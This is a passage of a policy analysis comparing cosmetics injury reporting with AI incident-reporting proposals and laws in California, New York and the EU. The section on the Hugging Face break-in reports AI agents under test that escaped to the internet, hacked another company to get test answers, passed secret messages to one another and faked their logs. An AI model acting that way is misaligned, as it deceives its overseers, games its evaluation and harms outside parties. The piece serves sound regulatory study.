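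The rule on fragrance allergens is also late. Until the FDA finishes it, someone who knows from a skin test that a particular fragrance ingredient gives them a rash may find only the word "fragrance" on the label. They can avoid every scented product or risk a rash. If they get one, their complaint may eventually appear on the dashboard, but a label naming the ingredient could have prevented the injury.

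Companies also have little official help with substantiating safety. As of April 2026, Blessing found no guidance on what counts as adequate evidence. An FDA web page mentions manufacturers' own tests, published research and findings from the industry's safety panel. It also suggests testing for bacteria, but does not specify which tests a company should do. A small company could therefore spend money on the wrong studies even if it is careful, and a careless company could argue that very little evidence is adequate.

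Two recent warning letters show what the FDA can do when binding rules exist. On June 2, 2026, it told Revlon that the company had not properly tested products for cancer-causing chemicals or mold. Claims Journal's *Revlon Fails to Ensure Some Products Are Safe, FDA Warns* (2026) reports that Revlon had relied on a supplier's tests without checking whether the supplier's methods were reliable. Although Revlon is famous for make-up, the letter appears to rest on the rules for drugs rather than the 2022 Act, because the FDA cited a manufacturer's duty to test "drug components before use in production".

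The other letter, sent to Private Label Skin Care in December 2025, was clearly based on drug rules. Global Cosmetic Industry reports that the FDA found poor quality control at the company's California factory and that 21 products, many of them sunscreens, were missing from the company's drug listings. If the same factory made one of its tinted creams without sunscreen, the drug standards would not apply to that cream, and the FDA has not yet written the cosmetics rules that would apply instead.

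## The Stanford proposal for adverse-event reporting on AI

Cosmetics companies have had to report serious injuries to the FDA since the end of 2023. In October 2025, four Stanford researchers proposed a similar duty for AI developers in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025). The paper draws mainly on reporting systems for medicines, vaccines, aircraft, cars and computer security. It starts from the premise that a product's maker knows far more about it than the government does, as in the WEN case.

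### Why testing before release misses some harms

A general-purpose AI model can draft a contract, summarize a patient's notes or talk to a lonely teenager, and its developer can't test every use in advance. Gailmard and colleagues argue that many risks depend on where and how people use a model. Other companies also train models further on their own data, which can unintentionally weaken the original safety features.

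Three of the four researchers make the case more briefly in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy paper from the university's AI institute. They compare AI with social media, where companies had no duty to monitor or report harms. As a result, policymakers learned little about problems such as damage to users' mental health until there was a crisis.

Cost is another argument for reporting. Licensing and audits need expert staff from the start, and the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studied advanced models, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, less than the FDA's cosmetics program had in 2016. But handling reports also takes staff, as the FDA's slow response to WEN suggests, so a cheap reporting system could still leave serious reports unread.

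### Who would report, and what

The researchers want core AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events. They suggest starting with safety-critical failures, malicious behavior that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Everyone else, including companies that build products on a model and the people who use those products, could report voluntarily. Voluntary reports would also cover less severe harms. The system could accept reports of near misses, events that almost caused harm.

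To design this, they reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems and compared 11 existing systems. The table shows five of them.

| System | Who reports | Legal protection for reporters |
|---|---|---|
| FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (medicines) | Manufacturers must; health professionals and consumers may | Protects health professionals who report voluntarily from civil liability |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary | Protects reporters from civil liability and from aviation regulators' penalties |
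| Early Warning Reporting (vehicles) | Manufacturers must | Reports may be anonymous |
| California data breach reporting | Organizations must, if a breach affects Californians | None |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary | No formal protection |

The narrow scope is meant to help officials find the dangerous errors, which would be hard if developers had to report every wrong answer. The researchers would let agencies widen the list as they gain experience, with regular reviews or expiry dates to ensure it is reconsidered. They acknowledge that a short list of extreme events could direct scarce resources toward speculative dangers and away from existing harms such as bias.

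Under-reporting is harder to fix, because a company that reports a failure may face lawsuits, bad publicity and closer scrutiny. The proposal includes a safe harbor that protects companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were willfully negligent or committed misconduct. Companies could also report confidentially and receive pooled industry data in return.

The proposed safe harbor goes further than the 2022 Act, under which a report is not an admission of fault but the company can still face enforcement. A safe harbor makes sense for a pilot who reports a mistake that nobody else noticed. Offering one to a large developer is riskier, because the developer could release a careless product, report the injuries on time and escape a penalty. That risk would be smaller if the protection covered only the failure to prevent an event, and not any failure to fix it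 afterwards.

Reports would go to a central office, which would pass them securely to the agency with the relevant expertise. For example, reports about medical products would go to the FDA, and reports about cars would go to the road safety agency. Where a reporting system already exists, the researchers propose extending it instead of building another. Academics and other outsiders would have access to anonymized data, so they could look for patterns the government had missed. A partnership called RADAR has done this for medicines since 1998, and it found some drug reactions faster than the FDA alone did.

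Gailmard and colleagues say lawmakers must specify what a report contains and when it is due, but they do not propose a form or a number of days. Other groups have proposed more detailed contents, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of their frameworks. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, would ask how people were using the system, how independently it acted and whether it directly caused the harm or only contributed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, would also ask for technical documents about the model and ask whether anyone can undo the harm.

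A short first report could borrow from both and give the model and version, the product it was in, the dates, what happened and who was hurt. Details about the cause could follow. A long form would probably deter the users whose voluntary reports the system needs.

The idea gained official backing in California before the Stanford paper came out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended mandatory reporting of a "tightly defined" set of harms, plus voluntary reports from users, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). This is weak evidence of independent support, because three of the four Stanford researchers also worked on the California report.

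### What voluntary databases collect

Some AI incidents already reach public databases even though no law requires anyone to report them. The AI Incident Database, one of the 11 systems in the Stanford comparison, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news stories. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026). The OECD also monitors news reports, and its count reached 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monthly count can exceed the AI Incident Database's yearly count because the two define and collect incidents differently.

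As with cosmetics reports, the 55 percent rise in the first database could reflect wider use and more publicity rather than greater danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that press coverage could also fall while harm rises, because routine failures stop being news.

An incident is recorded only if someone recognizes that AI was involved and someone then reports it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. Harms that build up slowly also tend to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot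 rarely produces a single event that somebody can report.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analyzed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that outsiders had discovered 456 of them, or 95 percent, and company monitoring only 24. This figure is better evidence of where the database gets its cases than of how often companies notice failures, because a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly may never enter the database. They also classified incidents partly by searching for keywords, which can miss relevant details.

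Even well-documented public cases usually lack the records an investigator would want. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists these as activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. Requiring developers to report incidents could fill this gap if the reports had to include this information.

### What happened with AI medical devices

The FDA already receives mandatory reports about medical devices that use AI, such as software that reads scans and apps that track blood sugar. These devices, unlike cosmetics, generally need FDA authorization before sale. Their manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions afterwards.

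In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how well adverse-event reporting works for these devices. They matched FDA lists of AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023 with reports in MAUDE, the agency's database of device problems. They say they studied about 950 devices, the FDA's total by August 2024, but their final dataset covers 823 devices and 943 reports.

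Of those reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Two types of product, a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood sugar monitor, accounted for 594 reports, or 63 percent. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98 percent of the reports. Their table does not seem to support this, because the four most-reported product types account for only 776 reports, or 82 percent.

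The concentration of reports in two products is little help in identifying dangerous devices, because those products may have had more users, or manufacturers that were more conscientious about reporting. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Many reports also lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for medical devices in general:

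| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73 percent figure may be a mistake, since the study's counts of missing entries for that question add up to 610 of 943, or 65 percent. That would still be well above the rate for all devices.

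The information that people did enter could mislead. In both reports of deaths, relatives of DarioHealth users had told the company about a death that did not appear to involve the monitor. Another report, recorded as an injury in the FDA's database, concerned a heart test that wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. A researcher who counted categories without reading the descriptions would have blamed the devices for all three.

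A larger problem is that some AI failures cannot be detected from a single case. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This does not prove the device is faulty, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, even though no single patient's result could show this. Detecting this kind of fault, like detecting the bias in the hiring model discussed earlier, requires testing across many cases.

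Babic and colleagues recommend several changes:

- Manufacturers would tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or the setting in which people use it.
- They would check whether the device treats similar patients alike and how well it works for different groups.
- The FDA would control the quality of reports more strictly.
- Labels would describe the people on whom the manufacturer trained and tested the device.

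The quarterly updates are the most useful idea for AI models generally, because they don't depend on anyone noticing an injury. The researchers also suggest independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would reduce false alarms but could delay valid reports by months. It is safer to report first and add medical details later, as the 2022 Act requires.

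*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 AI devices followed up to August 2024, suggests that reports are a useful but incomplete warning. Companies had recalled 14 of the 52 devices with reports in MAUDE (27 percent), compared with 29 of the 851 without any (3.4 percent). Devices with a report were about eight times as likely to have been recalled, but two-thirds of the recalled devices had no report. Some reports may have come after a recall, not before it, and searching by device name may have missed others. Even with mandatory reporting, the FDA and manufacturers evidently needed other ways to find faults.

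### A shampoo and a hosted model

Developers of hosted AI models could supply much better information than most manufacturers. The table compares what an investigator could expect to find after a complaint about a shampoo and after one about a chatbot.

| Question | Shampoo | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| How many people used it? | An estimate from sales or shipments | A count of active accounts, though one person may have several |
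| How did this person use it? | What the customer remembers | The conversation itself, if the company kept it |
| Which version was it? | The formula and batch, if the bottle carries a code | The model version and settings, if the company logged them |
| What happened to the person? | Usually the reason for the complaint | Often unknown unless someone tells the company |
| What else could explain it? | Illness, medicines or other hair products | Illness, family, work and everything else in the person's life |

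Gailmard and colleagues identify the lack of usage figures as a limitation of reporting systems. This should be fairly easy to fix for hosted models, because developers already count their users. A law could require them to include the number of users or conversations with their reports. The 2022 Act does not require comparable figures for cosmetics.

Developers can also use classifiers, programs that sort conversations by content, to search for problems that nobody has complained about. Classifiers miss things too, so a company still needs an easy way for users to complain. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

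Logs make it easier to establish what a model wrote than what effect it had. A developer can rerun a conversation on the same version of the model to see whether it gives similar advice, which no one can do with a customer's reaction to a hair product. But if a user followed bad advice after losing a job and stopping medication, rerunning the conversation won't show how much each contributed to any harm that followed. Comparing large groups of users who received different versions could show whether one version leads to worse outcomes on average, but not whether the model harmed a particular person.

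Privacy is a more serious obstacle for AI reports than for cosmetics reports. A complaint about hair loss may reveal a name and a medical condition, but months of chats can reveal details of someone's marriage, debts and fears. Removing the name may not be enough, since other details can identify the writer. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover personal information even from data that a company has disguised or combined. A regulator could accept a summary for most reports and ask for the full conversation only in serious cases, with the user's consent where possible.

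The logs may also belong to different companies. Suppose a student gets dangerous advice from a tutoring app built on another company's model. The app's owner has the complaint, the model's developer may have the log, and the student doesn't know which model the app uses. If three apps built on that model have the same problem, each owner might see one complaint while the developer sees none. AI regulators would need an equivalent of the factory number in cosmetics listings, such as a model name and version in each report.

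Public databases rarely solve this problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, mainly links each incident to the companies that supplied or used the finished system, rather than to the maker of a general-purpose model inside it. Adding those makers did not change the study's results, which concern what companies disclose to investors. Including them could matter much more to a regulator looking for a fault common to several products.

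### From a percentage to a number of people

OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, published the kind of figures that only a company with access to the logs could produce. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), posted on October 27, the company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent;
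- 0.07 percent showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania;
- 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). Multiplying the rates by that total gives the approximate number of people:

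800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 with signs of suicidal planning or intent

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania

Adding these numbers together would count some people twice, because OpenAI says some users fall into more than one category. Multiplying them by 52 would not give a yearly total either. The number of people showing signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people returned every week, to 62.4 million, if they were different people each week.

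The rate also depends on whether a company counts users or messages. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the figure for users. The lower figure does not indicate a smaller problem, because someone who sends 100 messages in a week and mentions suicide in one counts fully toward the share of users but adds only one message to the message total. A law that asked for "the rate of incidents" without defining an incident would let each company choose the more flattering measure.

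Some of the 1.2 million may not have been at risk. OpenAI warns that its system flags some conversations by mistake, which is hard to avoid when looking for something rare. If 700 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. More than 60 percent of its flags would be wrong. These error rates are invented for the example, because OpenAI's post does not give its own.

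Even a correct flag does not confirm harm. Many people probably open ChatGPT because they are already in distress, and the conversation may help some of them. OpenAI's figures do not show how many users got worse, how many hurt themselves or how many would have felt the same without the chatbot. To learn whether ChatGPT contributed, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

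OpenAI also estimated how often the model's responses fell short of the company's standards, and said an update had reduced such responses by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This estimate comes closer to measuring the product's faults, because it concerns what the model wrote rather than the state of the user. But the mental health experts who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

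### Which signals would count as serious events

If Congress copied the cosmetics duty word for word, the new law would cover few of these conversations, because companies only have to report events that someone tells them about. OpenAI would have to report a case if a mother wrote that her son had gone to hospital after weeks of delusional chats, but not the 560,000 users its own software had flagged, since none of them had complained.

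The list of serious outcomes would create further gaps. A suicide, a life-threatening attempt or a hospital stay for psychosis would clearly qualify if someone associated it with the chatbot. Suicidal planning without an attempt might count, because the definition includes events that need medical treatment to prevent a listed outcome. Strong emotional attachment would probably not count, even if a user had given up most of their friends. The Stanford list is no clearer on these cases, because a company deciding whether to report a suicide after months of conversations might not consider it a "safety-critical failure".

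If lawmakers instead treated every flagged conversation as a reportable event, they would produce more reports than the system could handle. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million users flagged for suicidal planning in one week, the work would take 200,000 hours, or a full-time week for 5,000 people. Reviewers would also be reading some of the most private conversations on the service, most of which would show no sign that the chatbot had caused harm.

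A better reporting duty would treat individual harms and flagged conversations differently. Developers would report each death, hospital stay or similar outcome within days of learning about it, even if the cause was unclear. They would report flagged conversations to the regulator as quarterly totals, with the number of users, the definitions and the estimated error rates. If the totals rose suddenly after a new version came out, the regulator would have a reason to investigate before any family contacted it.

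## AI incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

California has required developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power to report certain incidents since January 1, 2026. New York will do the same from January 1, 2027, and the European Union (EU) has had a broader reporting requirement since August 2025. The two state laws deal mainly with disasters, so a company could obey both and never report that its chatbot's advice had put someone in hospital. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in the summer of 2026, California officials decided the state's law did not require OpenAI to report it.

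### Who reports what, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliated companies, have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

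New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's but left marked differences elsewhere. Developers will report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to do so, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

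The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with Article 55, and the code adds deadlines.

The table compares these duties with the one for cosmetics.

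| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | US cosmetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of the systems | Company named on the label |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious adverse event |
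| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 business days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | National regulator | FDA |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly reports from a new state office | No routine publication of reports | No routine publication of reports | Searchable dashboard |
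| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on national law | None in the reporting section |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines a year later | Planned for August 2, 2026, before the EU moved to postpone its high-risk rules | December 29, 2023 |

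Suppose an AI company discovers an incident on Monday, March 1, 2027 and confirms the same day that it qualifies. Its report would be due in New York on March 4 and in California on March 16, while a cosmetics company would have until March 22. According to Axios, New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that spent three weeks deciding whether an event qualified could still be on time there. In California, it would have to argue that it had not "discovered" the incident until it made that decision.

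A California report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law does not require the model's version or the number of people who used it. A hosted model's developer could easily provide that number, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. A developer that learns more may amend its report, whereas a cosmetics company must keep sending new medical information for a year. Under the EU code, a developer should provide an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

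New York has also considered open-weight models. According to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. This is sensible, since the developer might have learned about the incident secondhand.

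California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general can seek fines only from large developers. A start-up with a very large model and little revenue would break the law by failing to report an incident, but would not risk a fine under SB 53.

### One injury or more than fifty

In the cosmetics case described earlier, Dana's blistered scalp was enough to trigger a report. California requires a report only for one of these events:

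- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer was not running a test designed to provoke this behavior.

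A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

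The EU's definition of a serious incident is closer to the cosmetics rule. It includes one person's death, or serious harm to one person's health, if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. It also includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover the biased hiring model discussed earlier.

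California's legislators wanted early warning of serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure how to respond. The narrow definition limits how much evidence the law can produce. If disasters on this scale are rare, the state may receive almost no reports, and it will not be able to tell whether the models are safe or are causing many smaller harms. A narrow list spares officials from sorting through thousands of trivial complaints, but adding hospital stays to it would bring in few of those.

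### A user hospitalized after bad advice

Suppose Marco, who has epilepsy, asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his medicine, and it tells him to stop immediately. He has a severe seizure and spends three nights in hospital, and his sister sends the conversation to the developer. Assume the model exceeds all the computing thresholds and the developer is a large company.

California would probably not require a report, because only one person is hurt, the threshold is more than 50, and nobody has stolen the weights or caught the model deceiving its developer. SB 53 does not define losing control of a model, so the sister's lawyer could argue that the developer "lost control" here. But a wrong answer is an ordinary error, and if every such error counted as a loss of control, the law's other categories would be largely unnecessary.

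The result might be the same if the chatbot gave 1,000 people this advice and all of them were hospitalized. A catastrophic risk has to arise from a single incident, and it isn't clear whether 1,000 separate conversations count as one. Even if they do, bad medical advice is not among the three kinds of conduct listed. New York's final law appears to use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it probably wouldn't cover Marco's case either.

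In the EU, the developer would have a much stronger reason to report. Three nights in hospital after a severe seizure would very likely count as serious harm to health. The Act also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, which plausibly includes harm from following its advice. Under the code of practice, the developer would have to report within 15 days of learning of its model's involvement, or within 10 if Marco died. It would need only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the advice caused the seizure.

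The EU text is less clear if Marco used another company's health app built on the model. Article 55 makes the model's provider responsible for reporting, but the Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI *system*, meaning the finished product. The app's owner would have a duty under Article 73 only if the app counted as high-risk, and an ordinary advice chatbot might not. If the app were a regulated medical device, the health injury would mainly fall under separate device rules. The model's developer might therefore be the only company required to tell the AI Office, even though Marco's sister complained to someone else.

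### Stolen weights and no victim yet

Now suppose hackers copy a frontier model's weights from the developer's servers. The developer discovers the theft a week later but does not know who has the weights. Nobody has been hurt.

SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer does not have to report a theft that has not yet killed or injured anyone. The 24-hour rule does not cover such a theft either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. If the thieves announced that they would use the model to attack a hospital the next day, the developer could still argue that SB 53 did not require it to warn anyone.

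Other parts of SB 53 offer some protection against weight theft. A large developer must describe how it secures its unreleased weights and follow that description, so a theft could expose a violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, and for that purpose it defines critical safety incidents to include weight thefts that result in damage to or loss of property. An employee who reasonably believes that a theft has created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe could lawfully tell the attorney general, even though the company has no duty to do so.

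If someone used the stolen model to hurt people six months later, the developer would have 15 days to report the harm after discovering it. But the developer cannot see what thieves do on their own machines. Officials would also have lost months when they could have looked for the thieves or warned likely targets. A duty to report the theft itself would give them that time, and it would be easier to apply because the developer would not have to trace an injury back to its model.

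The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered the theft of model weights if it gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final law appears to follow California's in covering such theft only if it causes an injury.

In the EU, a company that has signed the code of practice would have to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, because the code treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, which refused to, could argue that it does not have to report the theft because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. It might still have to report if losing the weights counts as serious harm to property.

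### The break-in at Hugging Face

Within months, a real incident raised the question of what California's definition covers. In June and July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the cybersecurity abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an investigation by the research group METR found that the agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

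Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to the broadcaster KQED. This delay matters for any reporting deadline because a developer cannot report an incident until it knows its model was involved. SB 53 did not require Hugging Face to report the intrusion, since the duty falls on the model's developer.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That looks right for most of the definition, since nobody was physically hurt and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but an attack must still be large enough to qualify.

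The category covering deception is harder to rule out, because agents that fake their logs are plausibly deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. They did so during a test, but SB 53 excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had told the models to hack, and a test of hacking is not obviously a test of whether models will falsify records. The state could still conclude that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A law meant to give early warning would work better if companies had to report such cases and let officials make that judgment.

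The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed the hack and let in outside investigators, who agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, since a stolen laptop should not require a report to the state, but agents that escape from a test and attack another company are much closer to the loss of control that worried legislators.

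In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Mission Local also describes later disclosures of unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, and a hijacked German website linked to OpenAI's agents. SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

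### What officials have enforced

California has not published any incident reports, and it is hard to tell whether it has received any because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of anonymized, combined information. The law covers so few developers that the office might have to leave out most details to hide their names, so the first summary may be uninformative even if companies have reported honestly. The FDA's cosmetics dashboard, by contrast, lets users search by product.

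No fine for failing to report an incident appears to have become public. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating a different part of SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. Such disputes are likely to recur because SB 53 lets each company write its own framework. This also gives companies some reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones.

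After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Fifteen states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

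California's case rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices (California Attorney General, 2026). Both apply to many kinds of company. They let the state act without showing that the hack was a critical safety incident, but only after the harm had occurred and others had uncovered it. The FDA was in a similar position with cosmetics before 2022.

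### Models below the threshold

SB 53 would not have applied to many leading models even if its list of incidents had been longer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the computing threshold in California's definition of a "frontier model", however capable they are.

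The way each law counts training could have changed this result. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then improve it with further training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SB 53 counts both stages. For example:

7 × 10^25 (original training) + 4 × 10^25 (reinforcement learning) = 1.1 × 10^26

This model is above the threshold, although its original training alone was not. Some of the Claude models might therefore have been above it too if Kaplan's figure had left out later training. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) links to a clarification on X by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes that training. If so, most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside California's definition.

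SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, so Anthropic could qualify even if most of its models fall below it. A LessWrong commenter thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded the threshold. But developers must report only incidents involving their frontier models. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, caused a disaster, SB 53 would encourage Anthropic to report it but would not require it to.

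SB 53 is also unclear about models built from other models. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds a small amount of training. The result seems to be a frontier model, because its total training exceeds 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that the start-up is not covered. The law also does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. If only the smaller model's own training counts, a very capable distilled model could fall below the threshold.

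New York's 10^26 threshold has a similar effect. The EU's presumption applies from a threshold ten times lower, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be well above it. Kaplan's statement does not show that every Claude model is above 10^25. However, the EU counts cumulative computation, including later training and the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

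Outsiders struggle to check any of this. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing used to train Claude have typically been too high. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

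California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Companies can usually predict how much computing power they will use because they plan their training runs, but outsiders have difficulty verifying the amount.

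One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its original training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but notes that reinforcement learning does not affect it. A law based on pretraining loss would therefore ignore later training, which SB 53 counts.

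A threshold based on training may be the wrong test for who must report injuries. Marco's seizure is no less serious if the model behind the chatbot was cheap to train. Even the smallest cosmetics companies must report serious injuries. An AI law could instead require reports from any company whose product reaches a certain number of users, since regulators could check that number.

### Federal attempts to override the states

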